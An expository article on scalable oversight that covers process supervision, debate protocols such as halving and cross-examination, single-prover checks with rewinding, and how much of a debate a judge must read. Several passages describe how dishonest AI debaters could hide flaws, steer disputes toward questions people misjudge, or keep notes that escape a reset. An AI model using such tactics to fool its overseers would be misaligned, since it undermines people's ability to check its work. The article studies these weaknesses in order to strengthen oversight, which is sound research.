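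The extra information helped. A reward model trained on the step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did better than a model trained on final answers, even though that model was trained on about ten times as many solutions. Because the two models were trained on different solutions, the team also ran a smaller controlled comparison, with the large reward model standing in for human labellers, and step labels did better at every dataset size. These results don't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which concerns rewards that add up and ignores constant factors and powers of T. They also don't show that step labels save human time, because a computer checked the final answers and those labels took no human time.

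### Judging a run before it ends

A segment or a step is easier to read than a whole run, but its value may depend on what comes later. In PRM800K, labellers could mark a step as neutral if it was valid but a poor suggestion, and judging this requires some idea of where the solution is heading.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly and loses one point with every step. In clip A the robot takes one step to the left, and in clip B it takes two steps toward the treasure. Clip A has the higher score so far (−1 against −2), but most people would prefer B. Someone who believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, would prefer A. The choice depends on how the person expects the run to continue, and that expectation can be wrong.

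A reward model that ignores this mistakes beliefs for goals. In chess, people will often prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, because they expect it to lead to a win. A system that learns to value the capture itself may take the queen even when that loses the game. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a partial run as

reward so far + the person's estimate of future reward from the last position.

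*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) applies the Bradley–Terry formula to these scores. The developer fits the reward and the estimate of the future separately, and uses only the reward for training. Marklund and Van Roy proved that this method recovers the person's goals even if their beliefs about the environment are wrong. They assume that the person compares partial runs by imagining a consistent future for each.

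The method corrects for mistaken guesses, but the developer has to learn a second function from the same data, which presumably requires more comparisons. It also doesn't help when the labeller can't predict how a run will continue. For example, a labeller forty steps into an unfamiliar proof may be able to check that the latest step is valid without knowing whether it is useful.

### When every step has to be right

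One invalid step can ruin a proof or a long calculation, so its quality can't be measured by adding up the quality of its steps. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A system that learns to maximise the number of good steps can therefore produce outputs that are mostly correct and still fail.

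Whole-run verdicts can become almost useless when runs are long. For example, a lock might have T dials, each with two positions, and open only if every dial is right. Nearly all random attempts fail, and a failure gives almost no information about any particular dial. For a problem of this kind, Ren and Xie proved that any method needs more than 2^(T−2) recorded runs to get within one eighth of the best possible success rate. That is about 262,000 runs for 20 steps and 268 million for 30. Comparing runs in pairs wouldn't help, since nearly every pair would consist of two failures. If each step is labeled right or wrong, a single run is enough, because the T labels reveal the correct position of every dial.

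Real tasks are usually more forgiving than a lock, but Emadi describes another way final results can lose information about early steps. If later steps partly hide the difference between a good and a bad early step, the information is multiplied by a factor η below 1 at each step in between. In an example with an η of 0.85, 10,000 final inspections reveal problems up to about 47 steps before the end, and reaching back twice as far would take about 20 million inspections. Running the process several times from the same point adds little information if the results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of repeats gives at most as much information as ten independent ones.

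Checking intermediate steps can remedy this. Emadi shows that the number of checkpoints must grow as T / log T, almost in proportion to T, to keep the amount of data from growing exponentially. If information fades at the same rate throughout, the checkpoints should be evenly spaced.

This fading doesn't occur when an early error always ruins the final answer. A wrong answer then reliably indicates an error somewhere, but someone still has to find it. For many tasks that people want to supervise, they can't check the final answer independently, so they have to look for errors in the steps.

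### Random spot checks

Checking a random sample of steps works well when errors are common. If 10% of steps are bad, the chance that n random checks all miss them is 0.9ⁿ. For 29 checks this is 4.7%, so the chance of finding at least one bad step is about 95%. The number of checks needed is almost the same for a thousand steps as for a million. At three minutes per check, 29 checks take about an hour and a half.

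A single flaw is much harder to find. If one of 1,000 steps is bad, 50 random checks have only a 5% chance of finding it. A 95% chance requires 950 checks, which take more than 47 hours. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad step among 1,000.

| Bad steps | Checks needed |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 1 | 950 |

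A clean sample is therefore good evidence that most steps are sound, but not that all of them are. If 29 sampled steps are all correct, it is unlikely that 10% of the steps are bad. That may be enough when the output is a collection of independent facts, but a proof with one invalid step among 1,000 would pass the same test 97% of the time.

These figures assume that people recognise a bad step whenever they look at it. If they do so only 80% of the time, a reader who goes through all 1,000 steps once has an 80% chance of finding a single flaw. A reader who wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps will also raise about ten false alarms, and someone has to recheck each one.

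### Searching by halves

Binary search seems to offer a solution. The judge asks whether everything up to step 500 is sound. If so, any error must come later, and the judge next asks about step 750. If not, the judge next asks about step 250. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities, so ten questions are enough to find the first error among 1,000 steps or establish that there is none.

The judge answers few questions, but each one can require a lot of reading. To say whether the first 500 steps are all sound, an unaided judge has to read them in order until an error turns up. That is the first error, so the remaining questions are unnecessary. If there is no error, the judge reads all 1,000 steps. The number of questions grows with log T, where T is the number of steps, but the reading time still grows in proportion to T.

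Halving saves time when the judge can test the midpoint without reading what led to it. For example, an accountant might have a trusted record of the correct balance for each of 1,000 days. If the books stay wrong after the first error, the accountant can find the day it happened by comparing about ten balances. This rarely works for arguments, because a claim in the middle can be true even if the steps leading to it are faulty.

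As in binary insertion, a single wrong answer can ruin the search. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, all ten answers are right only 11% of the time. At that error rate, each answer provides at most 0.278 bits of information, so a reliable search needs at least about 36 questions.

If nothing marks out the flawed step, a judge gains nothing by using earlier answers to choose which steps to read next, because reading a sound step rules out only that step. For a 95% chance of finding a single decisive flaw, the judge has to read 950 of 1,000 steps, or 9,500 of 10,000, unless an opponent points to the flaw or the judge knows which steps the conclusion is most sensitive to.

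## How debate reduces a long argument to one human judgement

In debate, one AI, the proposer, defends the result of a long argument or computation. Another, the challenger, disputes the result and narrows the disagreement to a single step that it says is wrong. The human judge then checks only that step.

### Halving the dispute

Irving and colleagues described a way to do this by halving. Suppose a computation takes 1,048,576 steps, or 2²⁰. The judge knows the starting state and the rule for each step but cannot follow the whole computation. The debate then runs as follows:

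1. The proposer states the final result and the state at the midpoint, after step 524,288.
2. The challenger says which half contains an error.
3. The proposer states the midpoint of that half, and the challenger again picks a half.
4. After 20 rounds, only one step is left in dispute. The judge carries out that step and compares the result with the proposer's claim.

If the final result is wrong, either the stated midpoint is wrong, or the midpoint is right and the second half contains an error. The challenger has run the computation and knows which. By always choosing a half that starts from a true state and ends in a false one, it reaches a step that the judge can see is wrong. If the result is right, an honest proposer states only true midpoints, and the judge finds no error whichever halves the challenger chooses.

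At three minutes per step, a person would need about 52,000 hours to check the whole computation, but only three minutes to check the disputed step. Doubling the length of the computation adds one round to the debate and no human judgements. The accountant who searched 1,000 days of books by halving needed trusted balances to compare with, whereas the midpoints in a debate come from a proposer who may be lying. The judge never has to decide whether those midpoints are true.

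Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576. Suppose the proposer claims there are 82,026. It then has to give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to 82,026. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, so at least one of the proposer's counts is wrong, and the challenger points out a wrong one. After 20 rounds of halving, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and tested one number for primality.

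The method depends on the challenger's knowledge. Rothblum (2026), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*, considers the same procedure without a challenger, where the judge picks each half at random. A cheating proposer can put its error in either half, so the judge has a 50% chance of picking the half with the error in each round. The chance of picking correctly in all 20 rounds is one in 1,048,576. For a 95% chance of catching the error, the judge would have to repeat the procedure about 3.1 million times, which is more work than checking every step.

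### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class includes who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and what a physical simulation will show after exponentially many steps, provided that a description of its state stays short.

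The judge in this theorem is an algorithm whose running time also grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can settle only questions it can answer within that time. If one AI system offers a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check. Letting a second system reply extends the range further, and so does each additional reply. When the number of replies can grow with the question's length, the range reaches PSPACE.

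Unlimited computing power is a strong assumption. Halving can settle a computation of 2³⁰⁰ steps in 300 rounds, but in the first round the honest proposer has to give the computation's state after 2²⁹⁹ steps, and no computer could get that far. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that the judge's limits need not be the bottleneck, but it does not show whether an honest debater with realistic resources can win.

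### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed that question in their 2023 work on *doubly-efficient debate*. They consider a yes-or-no question that some computation can answer in T steps, where a step may be a question to the human oracle. The proposer argues for "yes" and the challenger for "no". A debate procedure has to meet two conditions, for some fixed probabilities c above one half and s below one half:

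- If the true answer is yes, a proposer that follows the prescribed strategy convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever the challenger does.
- If the true answer is no and the challenger follows its prescribed strategy, the judge says yes with probability at most s, whatever the proposer does.

The running time of the prescribed strategies must grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, and the judge must be much faster than the strategies. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. A procedure that meets these conditions makes it easier, in a precise sense, to tell the truth than to lie.

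The simplest such procedure has three stages. The proposer writes out the entire computation, including its prediction of every human answer. The challenger claims that one step is wrong and lists the earlier entries that step depends on. The judge reads those entries and checks the step, which takes at most one human judgement. If the step is right, the proposer wins.

In an example from the same work, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher tells an AI system to find the relevant studies, leave out those with clear flaws, and combine the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is clear requires human judgement, so following the plan directly with 5,000 studies would take at least 5,000 judgements. In a debate, the proposer predicts all 5,000 judgements and records its reasons. The challenger picks one study on which it thinks people would disagree with the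 proposer, and a person's judgement of that study decides the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that both halving and writing everything out need only a constant number of human judgements, however large T is. In both, the honest debater's computing time is on the order of T log T, barely more than it takes to run the computation once. The procedures differ in the judge's time. With halving, it is on the order of S log T, where S is the size of a state, because the judge looks at every midpoint that the proposer states. That is quick if the state is a running count, but slow if it is the current draft of a 1,000-page law. When the proposer writes everything out, the judge's time is on the order of l log T, where l is the length of one question to the oracle. The log T appears because a position among a million steps takes about 20 bits to write down. (How many bits of the transcript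 a judge has to read in total is a separate question, with its own theory.)

The procedure that writes everything out relies on *cross-examination*, which lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript and lets all participants question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. A developer can do this by running several copies of the model, or by removing earlier messages from its context before asking a question. Separate copies make lying harder because their answers have to be consistent. If one copy gives the state after step 500,000 and another gives the state after step 500,001, neither can adjust its answer to match the other's. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends debate beyond PSPACE to problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

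The same approach works when the proposer has to find a solution as well as defend it. The proposer first writes down the solution, such as a plan for the caffeine study with a justification, and then every step of checking it. The challenger can object to any of those steps.

The constant in these theorems applies to a single debate. Training takes many debates, and judging 100,000 of them at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours. Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people judge only some of the debates. Such a model would have the same limits as the reward models and model judges described earlier.

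### Why one AI system is not enough

Computer scientists already had ways to check long computations with a single untrusted system, called a prover. The best known is the PCP theorem, which concerns solutions that an algorithm can check in a reasonable time. A prover can encode such a solution so that a judge who reads just three randomly chosen bits has a fixed chance of catching a mistake. The encoding turns the computation into algebra so that a single false step causes errors throughout.

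To do this, the prover needs the exact rule for every step, but human judgement has no known rule to encode. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem, and a similar theorem about conversations with one prover, no longer hold once the computation can consult a black box.

Suppose an AI system claims that people would approve all 1,048,576 clauses in a contract, when they would reject exactly one. The human answers are a black box, so a judge who can talk only to this system must check clauses at random, and needs about 996,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding the bad one. A challenger competing to win names the bad clause, and one person confirms that it is bad. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar theorem by Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser, which shows that for some black boxes, a single prover can't convince an efficient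 judge that a problem has no solution, even when this is true.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that the advantage of debate depends on having two equally able systems, one of which argues for the truth. If both systems lie, or if the honest one is weaker, the judge loses the help that debate is meant to provide. They show that a single prover can be enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share ε of the human answers changes. A false result then requires more than that share of false answers, so if ε is 5%, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding one.

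The prover must also commit to its answers before the judge picks the sample, and prove that the result follows from them. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work this takes by using the judge's control of the AI system. After each question, the judge resets the system to a saved state so that it can't adapt later answers to earlier questions. The judge asks the oracle on the order of 1/ε questions. In a test with an image classifier as the oracle, the judge asked a median of about 76 questions about computations that contained up to 67 million questions. The chance of accepting a false result was at most about one in a trillion. The protection fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the reset doesn't reach.

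Making seventy-six judgements instead of one seems a small amount of extra work to avoid having to trust either system. But the contract example isn't robust, because a single bad clause makes the claim false. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority. This helps with stray wrong answers, but not when the judge is looking for a single bad clause.

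### When people give different answers

So far, every question has had one fixed human answer. In practice, only three people in four might say that a study is clearly flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider the case where each answer comes from a randomly chosen person. The computation as a whole then outputs yes with some probability, and the debate is about whether this probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3.

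Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that halving fails in this setting. A dishonest proposer could choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. For example, each head in a run of 20 coin tosses is an ordinary result, but the chance of the whole run is one in 1,048,576.

In the 2023 procedure, the debaters toss the coin together. At each step, the proposer states the probability that a person would say yes, for example 0.75. Separate copies of the two debaters each give a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the recorded answer is yes if the result is at most 0.75. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.91, the sum is 1.53, which becomes 0.53, so the answer is yes. As long as one number is truly random, the result is too, and neither debater can steer it.

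The challenger can stop the debate at any step by objecting to the proposer's stated probability. The judge then asks many people the question at that step and compares the share who say yes with that probability. If the challenger never objects, the last recorded answer decides the debate, and no human feedback is needed.

Neither debater can predict the answers' probabilities exactly, so small errors must not change the outcome much. The Lipschitz constant K limits their effect. If each answer's probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kε.

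K depends on how the computation uses the answers:

- If the computation reports one answer picked at random from a thousand, K is about 1.
- If it reports whether the number of yes answers is odd, K can be as large as T. Suppose everyone would say no to each of 1,000 questions, so the number of yes answers is always 0. If the chance of a yes rises to just 0.1% per question, the number is odd 43% of the time.
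- If it takes the majority of T answers and people split evenly on every question, K is about 0.8√T. If they split 60:40 on every question, K is at most about 10, however large T is.

The procedure keeps the effect of prediction errors on the final result below 1/150, so each probability must be accurate to within about 1/(150K). Estimating a probability this precisely takes on the order of K² answers, for the same reason that settling a near-tie takes on the order of 1/Δ² judgements. The table shows how the required resources grow in the three theorems.

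| Procedure | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Halving, fixed answers | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Writing everything out, fixed answers | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Uncertain answers | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

A developer could carry out the computation without debate by asking a person at every step, which takes at most T judgements. The debate therefore saves human judgements only if K² is much smaller than T. For a computation of 1,048,576 steps, the saving disappears when K reaches 1,024, even ignoring constant factors. A majority vote over a long list of evenly split questions comes close to this limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to compute such fragile results anyway, because nobody can measure human opinion precisely enough for them to mean much.

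### Twenty million answers to one question

The constant factors matter a great deal here. When the challenger objects, the published procedure has the judge collect

192 × ⌈150K⌉² × log 100

answers to the disputed question, where the brackets mean rounding up and the logarithm is the natural one. For K = 1, this is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. At three minutes each, these answers would take about 995,000 hours. Asking a person at every one of the 1,048,576 steps would take 52,000. With these constants, debate starts to save judgements only when the computation has more than about 20 million steps.

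The honest debater is also guaranteed to win only 60% of the time. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, explains that the exact figure doesn't matter as long as it exceeds one half, because the developer can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. But a majority verdict that is right 95% of the time requires about 68 debates, or about 1.4 billion judgements if the challenger objects in all of them.

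These are unoptimised constants from a proof, and the theorem would hold with much smaller ones. Replacing one inequality in the proof with Hoeffding's reduces 19.9 million to 3.3 million. Letting prediction errors shift the final result by 1/12 instead of 1/150 reduces it further to roughly 21,000, and by the same argument the honest debater would still win about 54% of debates. A practical version would probably accept even cruder predictions and give up the guarantee. Even so, any method needs thousands of answers to tell whether 75% or 74% of people would say yes.

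The theorem also has a proof checked by the program Lean. The Lean version draws its random numbers from outside the debate instead of from the debaters, and it uses different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust over those in the paper. According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof also uses a slightly different definition of K, which makes the theorem a little stronger, and counts only questions to the oracle as time. The check supports the theorem's main claim, that the honest debater has the advantage, but it does not confirm the figure of 20 million samples, because the description gives the cost only as an order of growth.

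### What the debaters have to be able to do

All these theorems assume that the proposer can write out an argument that people could check step by step if they had enough time. An AI system may reach a correct answer without such an argument. For example, it might recognise fraudulent accounts from patterns in millions of earlier cases, without any chain of reasons an auditor could follow.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* offers a partial reply. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, and a widely held thesis in computer science holds that any ordinary kind of computation can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. A version of the AI's reasoning that people can check should therefore exist, but it could be enormously longer. If the number of steps is squared, an AI computation of a million steps becomes an argument of a trillion. The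 judge would still check only one step, but the proposer would have to produce the whole argument. The proposer could instead expand only the steps that the challenger disputes, though this can fail when neither debater can tell which step is wrong.

The debaters also have to predict human answers very accurately. Suppose an argument contains 1,000 human judgements, and an honest proposer predicts each one correctly 99.9% of the time. The chance that all 1,000 predictions are right is 37%. Otherwise, the challenger can point to a real mistake and win, even if correcting it would leave the conclusion unchanged. The procedure for uncertain answers is less strict, because the proposer can say that people would be divided. But with the published constants and K = 1, the proposer loses if its stated probability differs from the measured share by 1/600 or more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge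 that the model may overestimate how well AI systems know human judgement, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

The challenger needs about as much skill as the other debater to spot a well-hidden flaw. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws with a few key phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws did not notice. A debate over such a law would have needed an opponent who knew as much about drafting as Moses did.

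### A wrong verdict on the disputed step

One step decides the debate, so a judge who gets that step wrong gets the whole debate wrong. If the judge is wrong about the disputed step 20% of the time, the honest debater loses 20% of debates, whether the argument has a hundred steps or a million.

Some of these errors happen because the judge doesn't understand the step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debate ends at a single inference about concepts the judge doesn't know. Both debaters accept that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what these terms mean. The debater who objected to this inference can't switch to another one, because it has claimed that this is the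 proof's first mistake. But Irving and colleagues are unsure whether people are good at checking such inferences, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

Asking more people corrects errors that are independent of one another, and debate reduces the number of votes this takes. In sorting, an error in any of thousands of comparisons could spoil the result, so every comparison needed many votes. In a debate over fixed answers, people vote only on the one disputed step, and the number of votes needed doesn't grow with T. The table shows how often a majority gets that step wrong.

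| Chance that one person is wrong | Majority of 9 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 27% | 2% |
| 60% | 73% | 98% |

In the last row, most people make the same mistake, and extra votes make the wrong verdict more likely. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by what one already believes instead of by its logic. Besides majority votes, they suggest giving more weight to people who do well on independent tests of judgement, changing the instructions, training judges, and identifying the kinds of question that people cannot judge reliably. These other measures could reduce shared errors, but each needs evidence from outside the debate about which judgements are right.

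An average error rate is a poor measure of the danger, because the debaters choose which step the judge sees. Suppose most people would get only one step in 10,000 wrong. An argument of 1,048,576 steps then contains about 105 such steps. A dishonest challenger needs only one correct step that people would reject, and a dishonest proposer can place its error where people would approve it. In either case the debate goes wrong, even though the judges would look almost perfect on a random sample of steps.

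This isn't a failure under the theorems, because they define the right answer by what the human oracle says. They guarantee the conclusion that people would reach if they checked every step, and people who did so would make the same shared mistakes. Debate can save people nearly all of this checking without improving their judgement.

One proposed remedy is to let the challenger overturn a small, fixed share of the human answers, so that the proposer wins only with an argument that survives those changes. This protects against shared errors if they are rare and nobody knows which answers are wrong. But it is hard to decide which set of questions the share should be measured over. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but debaters trained to win could learn to steer the dispute towards unusual questions, where people are wrong much more often.

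## How much of a debate the judge has to read

Even when a debate ends in one small check, the judge has to find the disputed step in a transcript that can be millions of entries long. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how little the judge needs to read to do this. They represent a question as a yes-or-no function of N input bits, which might encode the text of a contract. As before, the proposer argues for yes and the challenger for no, and here both know the input and have unlimited computing power. After they finish writing, the judge reads single bits of the input or the transcript, and can choose each one based on the bits already read.

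*Debate query complexity* measures how much the judge has to read. It is the smallest ℓ for which there is a debate format and a judge who reads at most ℓ bits such that the honest debater can win on every input, whatever the other debater does. The count includes bits the judge reads from both the input and the transcript.

### Two debates about a small circuit

The bounds use Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute a simple function of two bits, such as AND or OR. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. Every computation on inputs of a fixed length has an equivalent circuit.

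Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has a salary or savings, and also has a guarantor or collateral. The input has four bits, one for each of these facts. Gate 1 computes "salary OR savings", gate 2 computes "guarantor OR collateral", and gate 3 computes the AND of the two results. An applicant with only a salary has the input 1, 0, 0, 0, and the right answer is no.

One kind of debate follows a single path from the output back to the input. The challenger says that gate 3 gives 0, so it has to point to an input of gate 3 that is 0, and it chooses gate 2. The proposer then has to defend the claim that gate 2 gives 1 by pointing to an input of gate 2 that is 1. None is, so the proposer points to collateral anyway. The judge reads the two one-bit pointers and then the collateral bit, which is 0, so the challenger wins.

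In a circuit of alternating AND and OR gates, the honest debater can always point to a value that supports its side, and the judge reads at most

depth + 1

bits. The method adapts a game that Karchmer and Wigderson devised to measure circuit depth.

The other debate uses cross-examination. The proposer writes down a value for every gate, and to defend "yes" it writes 1, 1, 1. The challenger names gate 2. The judge reads the gate's number (two bits), the value that the proposer gave for it (1), and the gate's two inputs (0 and 0). The OR of two zeros is 0, so the proposer loses. If the proposer had written 0 for gate 2 and 1 for gate 3, the challenger would have named gate 3. If it had filled in every gate correctly, the challenger would have named the output gate, whose value is 0. In general, the judge reads at most

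log₂(size) + 3

bits, with the logarithm rounded up.

For the loan, that makes five bits, one more than the whole application contains. The judge saves reading when the input is longer. A circuit with the same alternating pattern and 1,024 inputs has 1,023 gates and a depth of 10, so the judge reads 11 bits with the path method and 13 with cross-examination. Cross-examination requires much less reading than the path method when circuits are deep. If a circuit for 1,000 input bits has a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads 1,001 bits with the path method and 23 with cross-examination.

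### Why the judge needs at least log₂ N bits

If the answer depends on every one of the N input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ N bits in any debate. The judge's first read is always at the same place. The second can be at either of two places, depending on the first bit, and the third at any of four. Across all possible sequences of reads, a judge who reads ℓ bits can therefore look at no more than 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1 places.

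Every input bit has to be among those places. Suppose one of them isn't. Because the answer depends on that bit, there are two inputs that differ only there, one with the answer yes and the other with the answer no. On the first input, the proposer has a strategy that beats every challenger. If it uses the same strategy on the second input, the judge sees only what it could have seen on the first, and wrongly says yes. So 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least N. An input of a million bits therefore needs at least 20 reads, since 19 reads give the judge only 524,287 possible places to look and 20 give it 1,048,575.

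Some questions reach this limit exactly. For example, the input for the contract with 1,048,576 clauses could have one bit per clause, recording whether people approve of that clause. The challenger writes the 20-bit number of a bad clause, and the judge reads that number and the clause's bit, for a total of 21 bits. This is the minimum for an input of this length.

### Which questions logarithmic reading can settle

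Irving and colleagues showed that debate can settle every question in PSPACE, but they set no limit on how much of the transcript the judge reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the judge needs to read only O(log N) bits to settle any of these questions, and that reading O(log N) bits can't settle anything outside a slightly larger class called PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the computer also receives advice that depends only on the input's length and is no longer than some fixed power of N. The result includes this advice because the definition allows the judge to follow unrelated rules for inputs of different lengths.

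O(log N) bits are enough because any ordinary debate can be converted into one whose judge reads only that many. In an ordinary debate, the judge reads everything and then computes a verdict, which can be done by a circuit with m gates. In the converted debate, the proposer also writes down the value of every gate in the judge's circuit at the end, and the challenger names one that is wrong. A new judge checks only that gate, so the debate query complexity is at most log₂ m + 3. This result is the cross-examination lemma. An ordinary judge's running time is at most a fixed power of N, so m is at most N^c for some constant c, and the new judge reads at most c log₂ N + 3 bits. The size of the circuit for the original question, which may be enormous, does not affect this bound.

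Applying the lemma a second time does not reduce the number of bits the judge reads. A judge who reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, and applying the lemma to that circuit gives a new judge who reads ℓ + 3 bits.

For the other direction, suppose a judge reads at most a log₂ N bits. There are then fewer than N^a places where this judge could ever look. Rounds of the debate that contain none of these places can be removed, which leaves at most N^a rounds. A debater's later statements may depend on what the opponent wrote in a removed round, so the honest debater imagines some reply for that round and continues as if the opponent had given it. Its strategy wins against every reply, so it also wins after an imagined one. The judge's rule for where to look next fits into a table whose length is also at most a power of N, and the table can serve as the advice. The shortened debate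 has a manageable length and a fast judge, and such debates can decide only questions in PSPACE/poly.

### Twenty bits for a million

The number of reads that Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee will be enough depends on the size of the circuit, and the table gives that number for inputs of a million bits. They conclude that an input of that length requires only around 20 reads, however complex the question, but 20 is the lower bound, since log₂ 1,000,000 is 19.9.

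| Gates in the circuit | Most bits the judge reads | Gate values the proposer writes |
|:---|---:|---:|
| N | 23 | 1 million |
| N² | 43 | 1 trillion |
| N³ | 63 | 1 quintillion |

For a PSPACE question, the circuit in the first column can be one that computes the judge's verdict instead of one that answers the question directly. A more complicated verdict then means a larger exponent, and each extra power of N adds 20 bits. Sixty-three bits is still very little next to a million, so the order of growth still holds, but it is three times the stated figure. The challenger would have to find the error among a quintillion gate values, which would fill 125 petabytes.

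There is also a limit to "however complex". *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) recounts Claude Shannon's 1949 proof that most functions of N bits need about 2^N/N gates. A similar counting argument applies to debates. There are 2^(2^N) functions of N bits, but judges who read ℓ bits have only about 2^(2^ℓ × (ℓ + 2)) different rules. For most functions, ℓ therefore has to be at least about N − log₂ N − 1, which is 999,979 bits when N is a million. These functions have no short description and no computer could evaluate them in practice, so they hardly matter for supervising AI systems.

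### What more reading would say about circuits

The size bound also implies that if the judge has to read at least ℓ bits, every circuit for the question has at least 2^(ℓ−3) gates. Suppose someone proved that the judge has to read at least log₂ N + 6 bits for some question in NP, the class of questions whose solutions are quick to check. Every circuit for that question would then need at least 8N gates.

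When Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed this out, such a proof would have been a breakthrough. Most functions need enormous circuits, but nobody had shown that any specific function in NP needs more than about 5N gates, and that record was for circuits without exclusive-or gates. Cross-examination works with any two-input gates, and the record for circuits that may use all of them was 3.1N. Mishra and Santhanam raised that record in 2026. Ignoring smaller terms, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives their bound as 3.5N, while *A (17/7-o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) gives it as 4N.

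Progress was slow because the main technique, gate elimination, gains only a few gates at a time. The mathematician fixes one input bit, shows that this makes, for example, at least three gates redundant, and repeats the argument until none of the N inputs are left, which gives a bound of about 3N. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) notes that one formal version of the technique cannot prove any bound above 5N.

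In November 2026 an AI system passed all these records. OpenAI published an AI-written proof about the speed of matrix multiplication, and it contained a lower bound on circuit size that grows faster than any fixed multiple of N. The company had not drawn attention to the bound. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). It concerns *element distinctness*, the question of whether all the entries in a list are different. For a list of 2^w numbers with 2w bits each, the circuit needs more than

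(N × w^η − 3N) / 4

gates once w is large enough, where η is some constant above zero. OpenAI's computer-checked proof covered a different kind of network. The proof-auditing site Go Check Yourself, in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), added a checked proof that any Boolean circuit translates into such a network with little increase in size.

A proof that some question needs log₂ N + 6 bits of reading would therefore no longer set a record for very long inputs. It still might for inputs of realistic length, because the new proof doesn't give a value for η. If η were 0.1, the new bound would not reach 8N until w was about 2.8 quadrillion, when the list would have 2^w entries.

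The new bound doesn't show that judges have to read more. A problem that requires a lot of reading must have a large circuit, but the converse doesn't hold, and element distinctness has a short debate. Take 32,768 numbers of 30 bits each, 983,040 bits in all. The proposer says they are all different. The challenger names two entries that it says are equal, using 15 bits for each. The proposer answers with a position where the two entries differ, which takes five bits. No such position exists if the entries are equal. The judge reads these 35 bits and the two input bits at the named position, 37 in total.

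Every question a computer can answer efficiently may have a debate in which the judge reads only a few more than log₂ N bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this among their open problems.

### An older theorem with a constant number of bits

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves a theorem that seems to contradict the lower bound. It shows that a judge can settle every question in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of a debate, however long the input is. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues imagine a voter too busy to follow two candidates' debate, who hears a few randomly chosen sound bites and still works out with near certainty who won. They proved the theorem to show that for some PSPACE problems even an approximate answer is as hard to compute as an exact one.

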